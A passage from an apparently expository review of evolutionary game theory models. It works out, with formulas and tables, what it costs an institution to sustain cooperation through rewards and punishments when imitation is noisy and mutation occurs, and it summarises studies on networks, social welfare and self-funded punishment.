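During each of these steps there are N − k defectors to punish. Multiplying by (N − k)θ, adding up over all k and dividing by N gives the expected cost of one new defector:

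θ(1 + γ)N · [Σ (γ^k − 1)/k] / (γ^N − 1),

where k runs from 1 to N − 1. In the running example, this comes to:

| β | Cost of one new defector | With θ = 1.52 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200θ | 304 |
| 0.1 | 52θ | 79 |
| 1 | 4.2θ | 6.4 |
| 10 | 1.02θ | 1.6 |

As β grows without bound, the cost approaches θN/(N − 1), or 1.01θ. This agrees with the limit of N²θ/(N − 1) that Duong and colleagues (2025) prove for payments at every step.

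The cost varies widely around these averages. At β = 0.1, just over half of new defectors switch back before anyone copies them, and the institution pays only about θ. About one new defector in 3,000 takes over the whole population. Punishing defectors until no cooperators remain costs about 7,800θ on average, so these rare takeovers account for 5% of the average cost.

### How noise multiplies defectors

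A simpler formula shows why the cost rises so steeply. While defectors are few in a large population, nearly everyone they meet cooperates. About once per generation, a defector updates its strategy and switches back to cooperation with probability 1/(1 + exp(−βg)), which is its death rate. Also about once per generation, a cooperator compares itself with this defector and copies it with probability 1/(1 + exp(βg)), which is the defector's birth rate. The death rate exceeds the birth rate by tanh(βg/2), as derived earlier.

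The expected number of defectors descended from one mutant therefore shrinks at the rate tanh(βg/2). After t generations it is exp(−t·tanh(βg/2)), and adding this up over all future time gives 1/tanh(βg/2), which is the hyperbolic cotangent, coth(βg/2). The institution pays θ for each defector in each generation, so one new defector costs

θ·coth(βg/2).

This cost depends on how long defectors last and how many others they recruit. On average, a defector lasts 1 + exp(−βg) generations before switching back and recruits exp(−βg) others in that time. Those recruits recruit others too, so each mutation produces an average of 1/(1 − exp(−βg)) defectors, including the mutant.

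| β | Generations each defector lasts | Defectors per mutation | Cost in a large population | Exact cost for N = 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.95 | 20.5 | 40θ | 52θ |
| 1 | 1.61 | 2.5 | 4.1θ | 4.2θ |
| 10 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.01θ | 1.02θ |

Noise can at most double how long a defector lasts, from one generation to two. Most of the extra cost comes from cooperators who copy the defector before it switches back to cooperating. At β = 0.1, an average of 0.95 cooperators copy each defector in that time, so it almost replaces itself.

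The large-population formula underestimates the cost for 101 players at β = 0.1 because some groups of defectors grow by chance to a substantial share of the population. Defectors then meet each other more often, and these meetings cannot convert anyone to cooperation. With 1,001 players and the same net advantage, the exact cost is about 41θ. Under neutral drift, the formula gives an infinite cost, but the cost in a finite population is limited because the episode ends when one strategy takes over.

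The amounts also depend on whether the update rule lets one or both players in a comparison switch strategies. Here, only one can. Altrock and Traulsen note that in some earlier work either player could adopt the other's strategy, which doubles the probability of a change at each step. Episodes then take half as many steps, which halves the incentive cost of each new defector.

### The bill per head

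When everyone cooperates, a new defector appears with probability µ at each update step, which makes Nµ new defectors per generation. Multiplying by the cost of each and dividing by the N members of the population gives the punishment bill per head and generation:

µθ·coth(βg/2).

The cost per individual doesn't depend on population size, as long as the population is large enough for the approximation to hold. The large-population equation from the section on mutation gives the same result, because when defectors are rare, their share is roughly µ/tanh(βg/2), and the institution pays θ for each defector.

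The formula applies only while defectors remain rare. The descendants of different mutants then hardly ever meet, so their costs add up, even if one mutant's descendants are still present when the next mutant arises. With µ = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the formula predicts that 40% of the population will defect, at a cost of 61 per generation for 101 people. The exact calculation gave an average of 29 defectors, for whom the institution would pay 44.

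### Choosing the incentive again

An institution that knows how noisy imitation is need not keep the incentive at 1.52. A larger punishment costs more for each defector but leaves fewer defectors to punish. To find the cheapest size, write x = β(θ + δ) and set the derivative of θ·coth(x/2) with respect to θ to zero:

coth(x/2) − (βθ/2)/sinh²(x/2) = 0.

Multiplying by sinh²(x/2) turns this into sinh(x/2)·cosh(x/2) = βθ/2. The left side equals half of sinh(x), so the best incentive satisfies

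sinh(β(θ + δ)) = βθ.

There is exactly one solution with a positive net advantage. In the running example, it gives:

| β | Best θ | Total defector-generations per mutation | Bill per head at the best θ | Bill per head at θ = 1.52 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.35 | 1.08 | 1.5µ | 1.5µ |
| 1 | 2.76 | 1.43 | 3.9µ | 6.2µ |
| 0.1 | 9.4 | 2.5 | 24µ | 61µ |

A defector-generation is one defector present for one generation. With µ = 0.01 and 101 people, about one new defector appears per generation, so at the best incentive the institution spends a total of roughly 1.5, 4 or 24 per generation.

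As selection becomes very strong, the best punishment falls towards 1.02 and the cost of keeping the population cooperative falls towards 1.02µ. The cost approaches 2µ/β when selection is very weak, so halving β then doubles it, even for an institution that always chooses the best punishment.

Earlier calculations recommended different incentives for other purposes. In the deterministic analysis by Wang, Chen and Szolnoki, the cheapest incentive for a transition was twice the payoff gap, or 2.04. Using that incentive for upkeep costs 40% more than necessary at β = 10, where it is too large, and 10% more at β = 1 and 69% more at β = 0.1, where it is too small.

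The smallest incentive that secures 99% cooperation in the small-mutation limit can cost far more than necessary. At β = 10, this incentive is about 1.025, which gives cooperators a lead of only 0.005. Each mutation then leads to about 44 defector-generations, and the cost is 45µ per head, 30 times the minimum. The 99% target seems safe only because the small-mutation limit leaves out defectors who never take over.

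### Four channels

Mutation and noise raise the punishment bill in four ways:

- **New defectors keep arriving.** Even if players never copied anyone who was doing worse, a new defector would stay for about one generation. The institution would have to pay slightly more than 1.02µ per head.
- **Defectors last longer and recruit others.** At an incentive of 1.52, this multiplies the cost of each new defector by about 4 at β = 1 and by 40 at β = 0.1, or by 52 if the population has only 101 members.
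- **A larger incentive becomes worthwhile.** It limits recruitment, but the institution pays more for each defector who remains.
- **Defection occasionally takes over.** The institution then has to pay for the transition to cooperation again.

The second and third channels partly substitute for each other. At β = 0.1, the lowest possible cost is about 23 times the minimum of 1.02µ, because the incentive is 9.2 times as large as under perfect imitation and each mutation leads to 2.5 times as many defector-generations. If the institution leaves the incentive at 1.52, it spends little on each defector but has to punish far more of them, and the total cost is more than twice as high.

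The cost of the fourth channel depends on what the institution does after defectors take over. At β = 0.1 and θ = 1.52, restoring cooperation takes about 20 attempts on average, each starting when a defector mutates into a cooperator. If the institution punishes only during these attempts, restoring cooperation costs about 30,000. Since one new defector in 3,000 takes over, this raises the average cost of a new defector from 79 to about 89.

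If the institution also punishes while everybody defects, it pays 153.52 per generation without any effect, because the defectors have nobody to copy cooperation from and punishment doesn't change the mutation rate in this model. With µ = 0.0001, the population spends about 2,000 generations in full defection before a cooperator takes over. Punishing everyone throughout that time would cost about 310,000 and add roughly 100 to the average cost of a new defector, more than the 79 that the institution pays for punishment before a takeover.

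At this mutation rate, a takeover happens about once in 300,000 generations. An institution that plans for a few hundred generations could reasonably ignore takeovers, although they have a large effect on the average over unlimited time. At β = 1, or at β = 0.1 with the best incentive of 9.4, the probability that a new defector takes over is below 10⁻²², so takeovers have practically no effect.

### Why rewards are different

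If the institution rewards cooperators permanently, its bill per head is θ(1 − y), where y is the share of defectors. In a cooperative population this is close to θ, even if there is no mutation and players never make mistakes. With an incentive of 1.52 and µ = 0.01, the large-population equation gives the following bills per head:

| β | Share of defectors | Rewarding | Punishing |
|---|---|---|---|
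| 10 | 1.0% | 1.50 | 0.015 |
| 1 | 4.0% | 1.46 | 0.060 |
| 0.1 | 26% | 1.12 | 0.40 |

At a fixed incentive, noise makes punishment 26 times as expensive but reduces the cost of rewards by a quarter. The institution spends less on rewards only because it is failing to maintain cooperation, so there are fewer cooperators to reward.

Noise makes rewards more expensive when the institution has to meet a target. Suppose that at most 5% of the population may defect and µ is again 0.01. In a large population, βg must then be at least 0.388 according to the equation for the resting share of defectors, so the incentive must be at least 1.02 + 0.388/β.

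| β | Smallest sufficient θ | Rewarding | Punishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.06 | 1.01 | 0.053 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 1.34 | 0.070 |
| 0.1 | 4.90 | 4.65 | 0.24 |

The costs of rewarding cooperators and punishing defectors rise in the same proportion because both are fixed multiples of θ. Rewarding costs 19 times as much in every row because there are 19 cooperators for every defector.

An institution that punishes defectors can often spend less by setting the punishment above the minimum needed to meet its target. At β = 10, raising the punishment from 1.06 to 1.35 would reduce its bill from 0.053 to about 0.015, because the number of defectors falls much faster than the punishment rises. For an institution that rewards cooperators, the smallest reward that meets the target is always the cheapest, because a larger reward costs more per cooperator and also produces more cooperators to reward.

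The difference also determines how soon the total cost of upkeep exceeds the cost of the transition. With β = 1, µ = 0.001 and an incentive of 1.52, moving 101 people from defection to cooperation costs about 2,700 in rewards or 3,200 in punishments. Permanent rewards then cost about 153 per generation, so upkeep exceeds the cost of the transition after about 17 generations. Punishments cost only about 0.64 per generation, so this takes about 5,000 generations. A calculation that covers only the transition therefore omits far more of the cost of permanent rewards than of punishments.

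An institution can save most of the cost of rewards if it suspends them whenever everyone cooperates, as Duong and Han implicitly assume it does. It then pays nearly the whole population, but only while a defector is present. Each new defector costs about 102θ in rewards at β = 10, 250θ at β = 1 and 623θ at β = 0.1. The cost rises as β falls because noise lengthens the periods in which the institution has to pay.

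Suspending rewards while everyone cooperates works well if mutation is rare. At β = 1 and µ = 0.0001, it reduces their cost to about 0.04 per head, compared with 1.52 for permanent rewards. But at µ = 0.01, all 101 people cooperate at once only about 8% of the time, so the institution can rarely stop paying.

### Noise can create defectors under other rules

When people imitate others, noise alone cannot start defection in a fully cooperative population. This doesn't hold for every way people might revise their behaviour.

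*Introspection Dynamics with Mutation in Additive Games* (Foster, Knight and Krapohl, 2026) studies players who don't look at anyone else. Each player compares its current payoff with the payoff it would have received from the other action, and switches according to the Fermi rule. The paper derives exact long-run results for games in which the gain from switching doesn't depend on what the others do. One such game is the donation game, where a player always gains c by switching to defection.

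Without mutation, each player in such a game cooperates with a fixed probability whenever it updates, whatever it did before. An incentive can be added to this result by replacing the cost c with c − θ. With θ = 1.52 and c = 1, each player then defects with probability

1/(1 + exp(0.52β)).

This share is 0.5% at β = 10, 37% at β = 1 and 49% at β = 0.1. At β = 1, the institution would pay 0.57 per individual per generation in punishments even without mutation (µ = 0). Under imitation, it would pay nothing without mutation and only 0.06 with µ = 0.01.

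Mutation matters much less under this rule. Foster and colleagues show that symmetric mutation moves the share of cooperators linearly from its mutation-free level towards 50%. If players mutate to each action with probability 0.01, the share of defectors at β = 1 rises only from 37.3% to 37.5%. A deterministic model with perfect responses to payoffs would therefore understate the cost of maintaining cooperation mainly because it leaves out noisy choice, whereas under imitation it would do so mainly because it leaves out mutation.

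A larger punishment can still reduce these mistakes. With β = 1 and the same mutation rate, the cheapest incentive that keeps most people cooperating is about 7.5, compared with 2.76 under imitation, and it costs about 0.086 per person instead of 0.039. As β grows without bound, the two rules lead to the same result, because mistakes disappear and only the defectors produced by mutation remain.

### What a deterministic model leaves out

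Traulsen and colleagues provide a convenient way to separate noisy imitation from chance in a finite population. For a large population without mutation, they approximate the Fermi process by the equation

dx/dt = x(1 − x)·tanh(βg/2) + √(x(1 − x)/N)·ξ,

where ξ is random noise with an average of zero. Noisy imitation appears in the first term, where a lower β slows the spread of cooperation. Chance appears in the second term, which vanishes as N grows.

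Adding mutation and then chance to a deterministic model with noisy imitation shows how much each contributes to the cost of punishment. The table gives this cost per generation for the 101 people in the running example, with θ = 1.52 and µ = 0.0001. The last row assumes that the institution suspends punishment while everyone defects.

| Model | β = 0.1 | β = 1 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic, without mutation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
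| Deterministic, with mutation | 0.61 | 0.063 | 0.016 |
| Finite population, up to any takeover | 0.79 | 0.064 | 0.016 |
| Finite population, including takeovers | 0.88 | 0.064 | 0.016 |

Without mutation, the cost of keeping the population cooperative is zero at every intensity of selection, and it would also be zero in a finite population. Noisy imitation explains the differences between the columns, but it only multiplies the cost of defectors that mutation has introduced.

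Chance in a finite population matters mainly when selection is weak. At β = 0.1, the deterministic model with mutation accounts for about 70% of the cost in the last row. Most of the other 30% comes from groups of defectors that happen to grow large, and the rest comes from takeovers. If the institution also punished everyone during periods of full defection, the average cost would be about 1.8, and the deterministic model would account for only a third of it. At β = 1 and above, the deterministic model is accurate to within about 3%.

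The estimated cost also depends on the choice of deterministic equation. *Evolutionary dynamics, intrinsic noise and cycles of co-operation* (2010) points out that the Fermi process does not lead to the standard replicator–mutator equation in a large population. The replicator equation agrees with the Fermi process only to a first approximation under weak selection, when tanh(βg/2) is close to βg/2. Using βg/2 at every selection intensity would give a punishment cost of 2µθ/(βg) per head.

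That cost falls towards 2µ/β as the incentive grows, so the largest possible punishment would always appear cheapest. At β = 10, it would seem possible to maintain cooperation for little more than 0.2µ per head, compared with a minimum of about 1.5µ under the Fermi rule.

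## Which incentive schemes cost least when behaviour is noisy?

In the models so far, the institution spends money from outside the population. In *The competitive advantage of institutional reward*, Dong, Sasaki and Zhang (2019) make the players fund the incentives themselves, and find that the best scheme changes once players make mistakes. They use a public goods game with groups of four, r = 2 and c = 1, in an infinite population, so the payoff gap is −0.5. Before each game, every player pays a fee f. The institution then spends the group's 4f on rewards shared among its cooperators, punishments shared among its defectors, or a mixture of both. Players don't get their money back if their group has nobody to punish.

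Dong and colleagues judge each scheme by the players' average payoff after fees, rewards and punishments. They argue that groups with higher payoffs survive, and that these need not be the most cooperative groups.

Each cooperator adds a net 1 to the group's total payoff, so the average payoff before fees and incentives equals the share of cooperators, x. Rewards return the fee to the players unless a group has no cooperators. With punishments the players lose the fee, and they lose the same amount again unless everyone in the group cooperates. The average payoff is therefore

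- x − f(1 − x)⁴ with rewards,
- x − f(2 − x⁴) with punishments.

The following average payoffs come from the replicator–mutator equation that Dong and colleagues use, with a fee of 0.25 and a population that starts close to full cooperation. The mixture spends just under two thirds of the budget on rewards, the largest share at which full cooperation is stable without errors. A player who makes an error picks a strategy at random, so an error rate of 0.1 corresponds to µ = 0.05.

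| Error rate | Rewards | Punishments | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| 0.01 | 0.44 | 0.71 | 0.23 |
| 0.1 | 0.46 | −0.12 | 0.29 |

Without errors, rewards of this size let cooperators and defectors coexist, while punishments and the mixture keep everyone cooperating. The mixture does best because it returns most of the fee. But it has no safety margin, because a lone defector among three cooperators loses a reward of 0.17 and receives a punishment of 0.33, which together only just match the payoff gap of 0.5. When errors put two defectors in some groups, they share the punishment, and defection again gives the higher payoff. An error rate of just 1% reduces cooperation to 41%.

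Punishment works well only when the error rate is low. At an error rate of 0.1, only 37% of players cooperate under punishment, compared with 48% under rewards. Nearly every group then contains a defector, so the players lose the fee twice. They would be better off with no institution, with an average payoff of 0.16, even though only 16% of them would cooperate.

Dong and colleagues find that rewards give the highest average payoff at this error rate for every fee, group size and value of r they tried. At an error rate of 0.01, rewards are best only for small and large fees, and punishments or mixtures are better for intermediate fees. The ranking also depends on the intensity of selection. Only the ratio of the error rate to the intensity affects where the population settles, so halving the intensity has the same effect as doubling the error rate.

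If the players paid only for punishments that the institution carried out, instead of paying in advance, the average payoff under punishment would rise from 0.75 to 1 without errors, and from 0.71 to 0.94 at an error rate of 0.01. At an error rate of 0.1 it would stay at −0.12, because only 2% of groups have no defectors. The advance payment is therefore the main drawback of punishment when errors are rare, whereas the drawback when errors are common is the harm that punishment does to the players.

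### Rewarding or punishing, whichever is cheaper

In *Cost optimisation of hybrid institutional incentives for promoting cooperation in finite populations*, an institution counts the cooperators at every step and either rewards all of them or punishes all the defectors, whichever costs less. If both incentives are equally efficient, it rewards cooperators while they are the minority and punishes defectors once cooperators are the majority.

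A reward and a punishment of the same size have the same effect on imitation, so switching between them doesn't change how the population evolves. Using whichever costs less at each population composition therefore can't cost more than using only rewards or only punishments, as Duong, Durbac and Han prove. A single incentive costs as little only if it is at least N − 1 times as efficient as the other, or 100 times in the running example.

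With θ = 1.52 and equal numbers of episodes starting from each uniform state, the average costs per episode in the running example are:

| β | Rewards | Punishments | Whichever is cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80,400 | 80,400 | 21,300 |
| 1 | 72,100 | 64,700 | 17,300 |
| Without bound | 48,000 | 40,300 | 10,700 |

The combined scheme saves about three quarters of the cost. Under neutral drift, for example, it costs N²θ times the sum of 1/max(j, N − j) over all mixed compositions. That sum is 1.38 for 101 players and approaches 2 ln 2, or 1.39, as the population grows. The corresponding sum for a single incentive, H, is 5.19 for 101 players and grows with the logarithm of N.

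The deterministic formulas show why the logarithm disappears. Rewards become expensive as cooperation rises from half to full, and punishments are expensive as it rises from almost none to half. The combined scheme avoids both by using rewards below half and punishments above it. In the running example it would pay about 2.1 per head for each half of the rise, however close to 0% cooperation starts and however close to 100% it finishes.

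Noise still raises the cost. For large populations, Duong, Durbac and Han prove that the expected cost approaches

N²θ ln 2 · (1 + exp(−β|g|)).

The factor in brackets lies between 1 and 2, so at a fixed incentive noisy imitation can at most double the average cost of an episode. But noisy imitation also makes attempts at a transition fail more often. Including failed attempts, moving the population from defection to cooperation at β = 1 in the running example costs about 86,000 with the combined scheme, 269,000 with rewards and 327,000 with punishments.

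Paying more than the minimum can also save money at a lower intensity of selection than with rewards alone. With three players, b = 2 and c = 1, the cost first dips as the incentive grows when β exceeds 3.67. For rewards alone the critical value is 5.47. (The proof covers incentives that are equally efficient, and Duong, Durbac and Han conjecture the same result for others.)

Once most people cooperate, the combined scheme only punishes, so the cost of maintaining cooperation depends on how often mutation introduces new defectors. The scheme therefore makes the transition to cooperation cheaper and also uses the cheaper way of maintaining it. However, the institution must be able both to reward and to punish, and must know at every step which group is smaller. A miscount near an even split adds little to the cost, because rewarding cooperators and punishing defectors then cost almost the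 same.

### Paying only while cooperators are few

Another way to save is to stop paying once there are enough cooperators. Duong and colleagues study an institution that rewards cooperators only while there are at most t of them. They use this threshold because cooperators may be able to survive by themselves once they are common, and because spreading the money over too many people may leave each with too little to change anybody's behaviour.

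In games with a constant payoff gap, the first reason doesn't hold. Defectors outside the rewarded range earn more than cooperators however common cooperation is. In the small-mutation limit, the ratio of time in cooperation to time in defection becomes

exp(β[(N − 1)δ + tθ]),

because the gap works against cooperators at all N − 1 mixed compositions, while the reward helps them at only t. To achieve cooperation for a share ω of the time, the reward must be at least

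θ₀ = [ln(ω/(1 − ω))/β − (N − 1)δ]/t.

In the running example, a target of 50% requires a reward of 1.02 if the institution pays whenever the population contains both cooperators and defectors. The required reward rises to 2.04 if the institution stops paying at 50 cooperators, and to 102 if it stops at one.

Whether the larger but rarer reward saves money depends on the intensity of selection. The smallest example has three players, with b = 2 and c = 1. Suppose the target is 70% cooperation and the institution pays the smallest sufficient reward in each case:

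| β | Cost if it rewards one or two cooperators | Cost if it rewards only a lone cooperator |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 85 | 73 |
| 1 | 33 | 122 |
| 10 | 28 | 6 billion |

Under weak selection, the threshold saves the institution 14%. Under strong selection it is extremely expensive, because the population keeps moving between one and two cooperators. A lone cooperator is rewarded and so earns more than the defectors, which leads one of them to cooperate too. Neither cooperator is then rewarded, so one goes back to defecting, and the institution has to reward the other again.

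Duong and colleagues prove that, for t = 1 and a reward large enough to favour the lone cooperator, the cost grows without bound as β increases. In the running example, the population starts with one cooperator and the institution pays 1.52 per step only while there is one. With two cooperators and no reward, the number almost certainly falls back to one before everyone cooperates. The episode therefore ends only when the lone cooperator copies a defector, which happens with probability 1/(1 + exp(βg)) each time the population leaves that composition. The average number of stays there is 1 + exp(βg), or 2.6 at β = 1, 149 at β = 10 and 22,000 at β = 20. A stay lasts 102 steps, so the total costs are about 410, 23,000 and 3.4 million. This spending produces almost no cooperation, since the long-run ratio is exp(−100.48β).

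The formula for θ₀ gives a reward of 102 for 50% cooperation, but raising the reward to that level makes matters worse, because at β = 1 an episode would then last more than 10⁴⁰ generations. The formula relies on the small-mutation limit, which leaves out the time the population spends between the two uniform states. Here, that would be nearly all of the time.

The difficulty is the same as in the snowdrift game. The reward favours cooperators below the threshold t and the game favours defectors above it, so strong selection holds the population near t. A threshold makes more sense in games such as the stag hunt, where cooperation sustains itself once it is common. It can also help in a donation game under weak selection, where chance carries the population past the threshold. Han and Tran-Thanh found a wide range of thresholds that cost less than rewarding cooperators whenever the population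 is mixed, but their results depended strongly on selection intensity.

When the threshold t is 1, the cost never falls as the reward grows, so the smallest sufficient reward is the cheapest. Duong and colleagues' calculations suggest that the same is true in small populations for every threshold below N − 1.

### Using local information

Thresholds can work better when the institution applies them to neighbourhoods instead of the whole population. In *Fostering Cooperation in Structured Populations Through Local and Global Interference Strategies*, Han, Lynch and colleagues place 10,000 players on a square grid, where each plays with four neighbours. Two cooperators earn 1 each, a defector earns 1.8 from a cooperator, and every other payoff is 0. After each round, each player copies its highest-scoring neighbour.

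A global institution in this model rewards every cooperator as long as the total number of cooperators is below a threshold. If the threshold is well below 100%, cooperation cycles, rising until the payments stop and falling until they resume. A local institution pays each cooperator who has at most a given number of cooperating neighbours. If that number is two or lower, cooperation settles at a level that the institution has to keep paying to maintain in every generation. If it is three, cooperation soon reaches 100% and the payments can end.

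The local rule works because cooperators can switch to defection only by copying a defecting neighbour. A defector surrounded by cooperators earns 7.2, while each of its neighbours earns at most 3 from the game. Rewarding every cooperator converts such defectors if the reward exceeds 4.2. The local rule needs a reward of 5.2 but pays nothing to cooperators who have no defecting neighbour, so its total cost is much lower. Han, Lynch and colleagues report that their conclusions also hold for noisy copying. However, their model has no mutation, so the saving is in the cost of reaching cooperation.

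Cimpeanu, Perret and Han (2021), in *Promoting Fair Proposers, Fair Responders or Both?*, include mutation but study a different game, the ultimatum game. A proposer suggests how to divide a sum of 1, and a responder accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, neither player gets anything. Proposers offer either 0.5 or 0.1, and responders accept either both offers or only 0.5. The institution aims to maximise the share of players who make the fair offer of 0.5.

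The simulations again use 10,000 players on a grid. Players sum their payoffs over four neighbours and follow the Fermi rule with β = 10. A mutating player picks one of the four strategies at random. For each target, the table shows the lowest total spending on rewards over 500 generations that Cimpeanu, Perret and Han found. A dash means no scheme reached the target.

| Mutation rate | Share of fair offers | Global information | Local information |
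|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 90% | 530 | 1,395 |
| 0.0001 | 99% | 999 | 1,395 |
| 0.01 | 90% | 1,747 | 4,352 |
| 0.01 | 99% | 487,514 | 5,957 |
| 0.2 | 75% | 358,089 | 150,777 |
| 0.2 | 90% | – | – |

At the lowest mutation rate, global information is cheaper. The institution pays only while at most 30% of players are fair, and fairness then spreads without further payments. At a mutation rate of 0.01, the same approach still works for a target of 90%. But mutation keeps starting clusters of unfair players, so the global institution can meet a target of 99% only by paying nearly everybody all the time. Paying 0.1 to each of 10,000 players in each of 500 generations costs 500,000, which is almost exactly the cost in the table.

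The local institution avoids this by paying only players who have at most one neighbour with the strategy it supports. Its cost for 99% fairness is 82 times lower. Raising the mutation rate from 0.0001 to 0.01 multiplies the local institution's cost by about four and the global institution's by nearly 500.

At a mutation rate of 0.2, a fifth of the players choose at random in every generation, and half of those make unfair offers. At least 10% of offers are therefore unfair however much the institution spends, which is why no scheme could keep fairness above 90%.

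In the model without mutation and with deterministic copying, the cheapest ways to reach 99% fairness cost 5,488 with global information and 2,513 with local information. An institution relying on this model would expect local information to cut its costs by about half. With noise and mutation, local information can make the policy 40% more expensive or 99% cheaper, depending on the mutation rate.

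### When rewards backfire

On a grid, everybody has the same number of neighbours. In many real networks, most people have few connections and a few people, the hubs, have very many. Models called scale-free networks reproduce this pattern. *Exogenous Rewards for Promoting Cooperation in Scale-Free Networks* (Cimpeanu, Han and Santos, 2019) studies 5,000 players on such networks, with an average of four neighbours each. They play the same game as on the grid and copy their highest-scoring neighbour.

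The results depend on clustering, which is how often two neighbours of the same player are also neighbours of each other. With high clustering, the players who start out at the hubs usually determine whether cooperation or defection spreads, and a small reward can be enough to make cooperation spread. Paying rewards when more than half of the players already cooperate raises the cost but brings little benefit.

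With low clustering, most players cooperate even without an institution, and moderate rewards can reduce cooperation. The rewards keep cooperators alive next to defectors without making the defectors cooperate. The defectors keep exploiting the rewarded cooperators, earn high scores and spread into groups that would otherwise have stayed cooperative. Cooperation then rises and falls in cycles, and the institution keeps paying throughout.

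Rewarding only the best-connected cooperators doesn't help in these networks, because the hubs already cooperate and the remaining defectors are among poorly connected players. Rewarding only cooperators who have at least a minimum number of connections and no more than a set number of cooperating neighbours almost eliminates the harmful cycles, even when the minimum is very low. This rule is a cautious choice when the institution doesn't know how clustered the network is, although it sometimes increases cooperation slightly less.

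Cimpeanu, Han and Santos expected noisy copying to make these cycles rarer or remove them. Their follow-up, *Does Spending More Always Ensure Higher Cooperation?* (Cimpeanu, Santos and Han, 2023), tested noisy copying with the Fermi rule and found that careless rewards still damaged cooperation. The damage also appeared in highly clustered networks, where it had been mostly absent under deterministic copying. A deterministic analysis of such networks would therefore miss the risk that an institution pays for rewards that reduce cooperation.

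None of these network studies includes the institution's cost of gathering information. Counting the cooperators in a whole population is simpler than inspecting every neighbourhood, so monitoring may use up part of what local schemes save. The number of connections is often nearly free to observe, for example on a social network that displays it.

### When the goal is social welfare

The cheapest scheme for the institution may be a poor one for the population. In social welfare (total payoff minus the institution's spending), the cost of a punishment counts twice, once as the institution's spending and once as the punished player's loss. A fully efficient reward has no net cost because the recipient gains everything the institution spends.

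Noise widens this difference because it increases the number of defectors. The table shows welfare per head in the running example's game for a large population with θ = 1.52 and µ = 0.01. Full cooperation without spending would give a welfare of 1 per head. The last column shows how efficient rewards must be for welfare to be at least as high as under fully efficient punishment.

| β | Rewards | Punishments | Break-even efficiency of rewards |
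|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| 0.1 | 0.74 | −0.06 | 0.59 |

Under strong selection, punishment becomes the better choice once just over 2% of the money spent on rewards is lost. The institution rewards 99% of the population in every generation but punishes only 1%, so small losses on rewards add up. At β = 0.1, rewards remain better even if 40% of the money is lost. Punishment at this β leaves the population worse off than no incentive, as in Dong and colleagues' model with frequent errors.

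Han, Duong and Perc (2024), in *Evolutionary mechanisms that promote cooperation may not promote social welfare*, study the same donation game with 50 players, β = 0.1 and µ = 0.001. They find that the incentive that maximises welfare is often smaller than the one that maximises cooperation. If a reward has an efficiency of 0.7, so that raising a payoff by 0.7 costs the institution 1, welfare is highest at an incentive size of about 1.2. For a punishment with an efficiency of 3, the best size is about 1.6. They put cooperation at these points at roughly 50% and 80%, although larger incentives would bring it close to 100%. (The formula for rare mutation gives higher levels, 69% and 94%.)

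The reason is clearest for inefficient rewards. At an efficiency of 0.7, each reward of size θ reduces welfare by 0.43θ. A cooperator adds 1 to the population's payoff, so at θ = 1.2 each one contributes a net 0.49. A larger reward produces more cooperators but lowers the net contribution of each. At an efficiency above 1, each reward adds to welfare, so welfare keeps rising with reward size even if nobody's behaviour changes.

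Han and colleagues also report that punishment produces positive welfare only if its efficiency is above 2. That is hard to reconcile with an institution that pays only for the defectors it punishes. At their figures of 80% cooperation and an incentive size of 1.6, the players earn 0.8 per head from the game and lose 0.32 to punishments. With an efficiency of 1, the institution spends another 0.32, which leaves welfare at 0.16. Their requirement would be easier to understand if the institution had to fund its capacity to punish in advance. Their broader finding, that rewards give positive welfare under a wider range of conditions, agrees with the table above for noisy populations.

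Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2025), in *Social welfare optimisation in well-mixed and structured populations*, apply the welfare criterion to Duong and Han's model of rewards. They too find that the best incentive for welfare can differ from the cheapest one. But for well-mixed populations, they sum welfare only over the mixed compositions of a single episode. In the donation game, they multiply the expected number of steps at each composition by the number of cooperators there and by what each cooperator contributes, then add up the results.

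An episode therefore scores higher when the strategies coexist for a long time than when cooperation takes over quickly, because the time after the takeover doesn't count. With fully efficient rewards in the running example, an episode scores 52,900 under neutral drift but only 31,600 under strong selection, where a sufficient incentive makes cooperation practically permanent. When rewards are inefficient and selection is strong, the recommended incentive exactly cancels the payoff gap, which leaves the population drifting, with cooperation only half of the time. An institution that cares about the long run would need to count the periods of full cooperation, and would then choose a larger incentive.

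Their simulations on a grid don't have this problem, because they run for a fixed 50 generations. Nguyen and colleagues use the same game as Han, Lynch and colleagues and reward cooperators who have at most three cooperating neighbours. Among rewards that kept more than 90% of players cooperating, a reward of about 2.6 cost the least, while one of about 3.0 gave the highest welfare. These rewards are fully efficient, so all the spending reaches players as payoffs, and spending more affects welfare only by changing cooperation. An institution with a tight budget would still prefer 2.6. Because the simulations leave out mutation, they don't show whether the same two rewards would remain best for a population that has to be kept cooperative.

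## What happens when the players themselves pay for punishment?

Players who pay for punishment themselves lower their own payoffs, so others become less likely to copy them, a problem that an outside institution does not face. *Via Freedom to Coercion* (Hauert, Traulsen and colleagues, 2007) studies this problem in the game that Wu and colleagues later used to test weak selection. The game has groups of five, r = 3, c = 1 and a population of 100. Punishers contribute, then pay 0.3 for each defector in their group to fine that defector 1.

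Fines of this size make defection unprofitable even when only 11 players in a population of 100 are punishers. Without the fines, a defector earns 0.42 more than a cooperator. A lone defector among punishers meets four of them in every game and loses 4 in fines.

But cooperators are second-order free-riders, meaning that they contribute to the public good and benefit from this protection but don't help punish defectors. If a share y of the population defects, a punisher faces an average of 4y defectors per game and so earns 1.2y less than a cooperator. When nobody defects, the two earn the same.

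### How punishment disappears

This example assumes the small-mutation limit and players who never copy anyone doing worse than themselves. The population starts as 100 punishers. A mutant defector earns less than the punishers and soon switches back to punishing. A mutant cooperator earns the same as the punishers, so its strategy can spread by neutral drift, and it replaces punishment with probability 1/100. Half of all mutants are cooperators, so this happens after about 200 mutations on average.

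After the punishers have gone, everybody still contributes and payoffs are as high as before. But the next defector is not fined, so defection takes over. In this game the population cannot then return to cooperation. A lone cooperator earns less than the defectors, and a lone punisher earns even less, because fining the four defectors in its group lowers its payoff by another 1.2. Hauert and colleagues calculate that even with somewhat noisier copying, the population spends almost all its time in defection.

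The result is different under weak selection. *The Emergence of Altruistic Punishment* (2007), an earlier version of the same paper, gives a condition for punishers to be the most common type there. With c = 1, a fine F and a cost k of imposing it, the condition is

3(n − r) < n(n − 1)(F − k).
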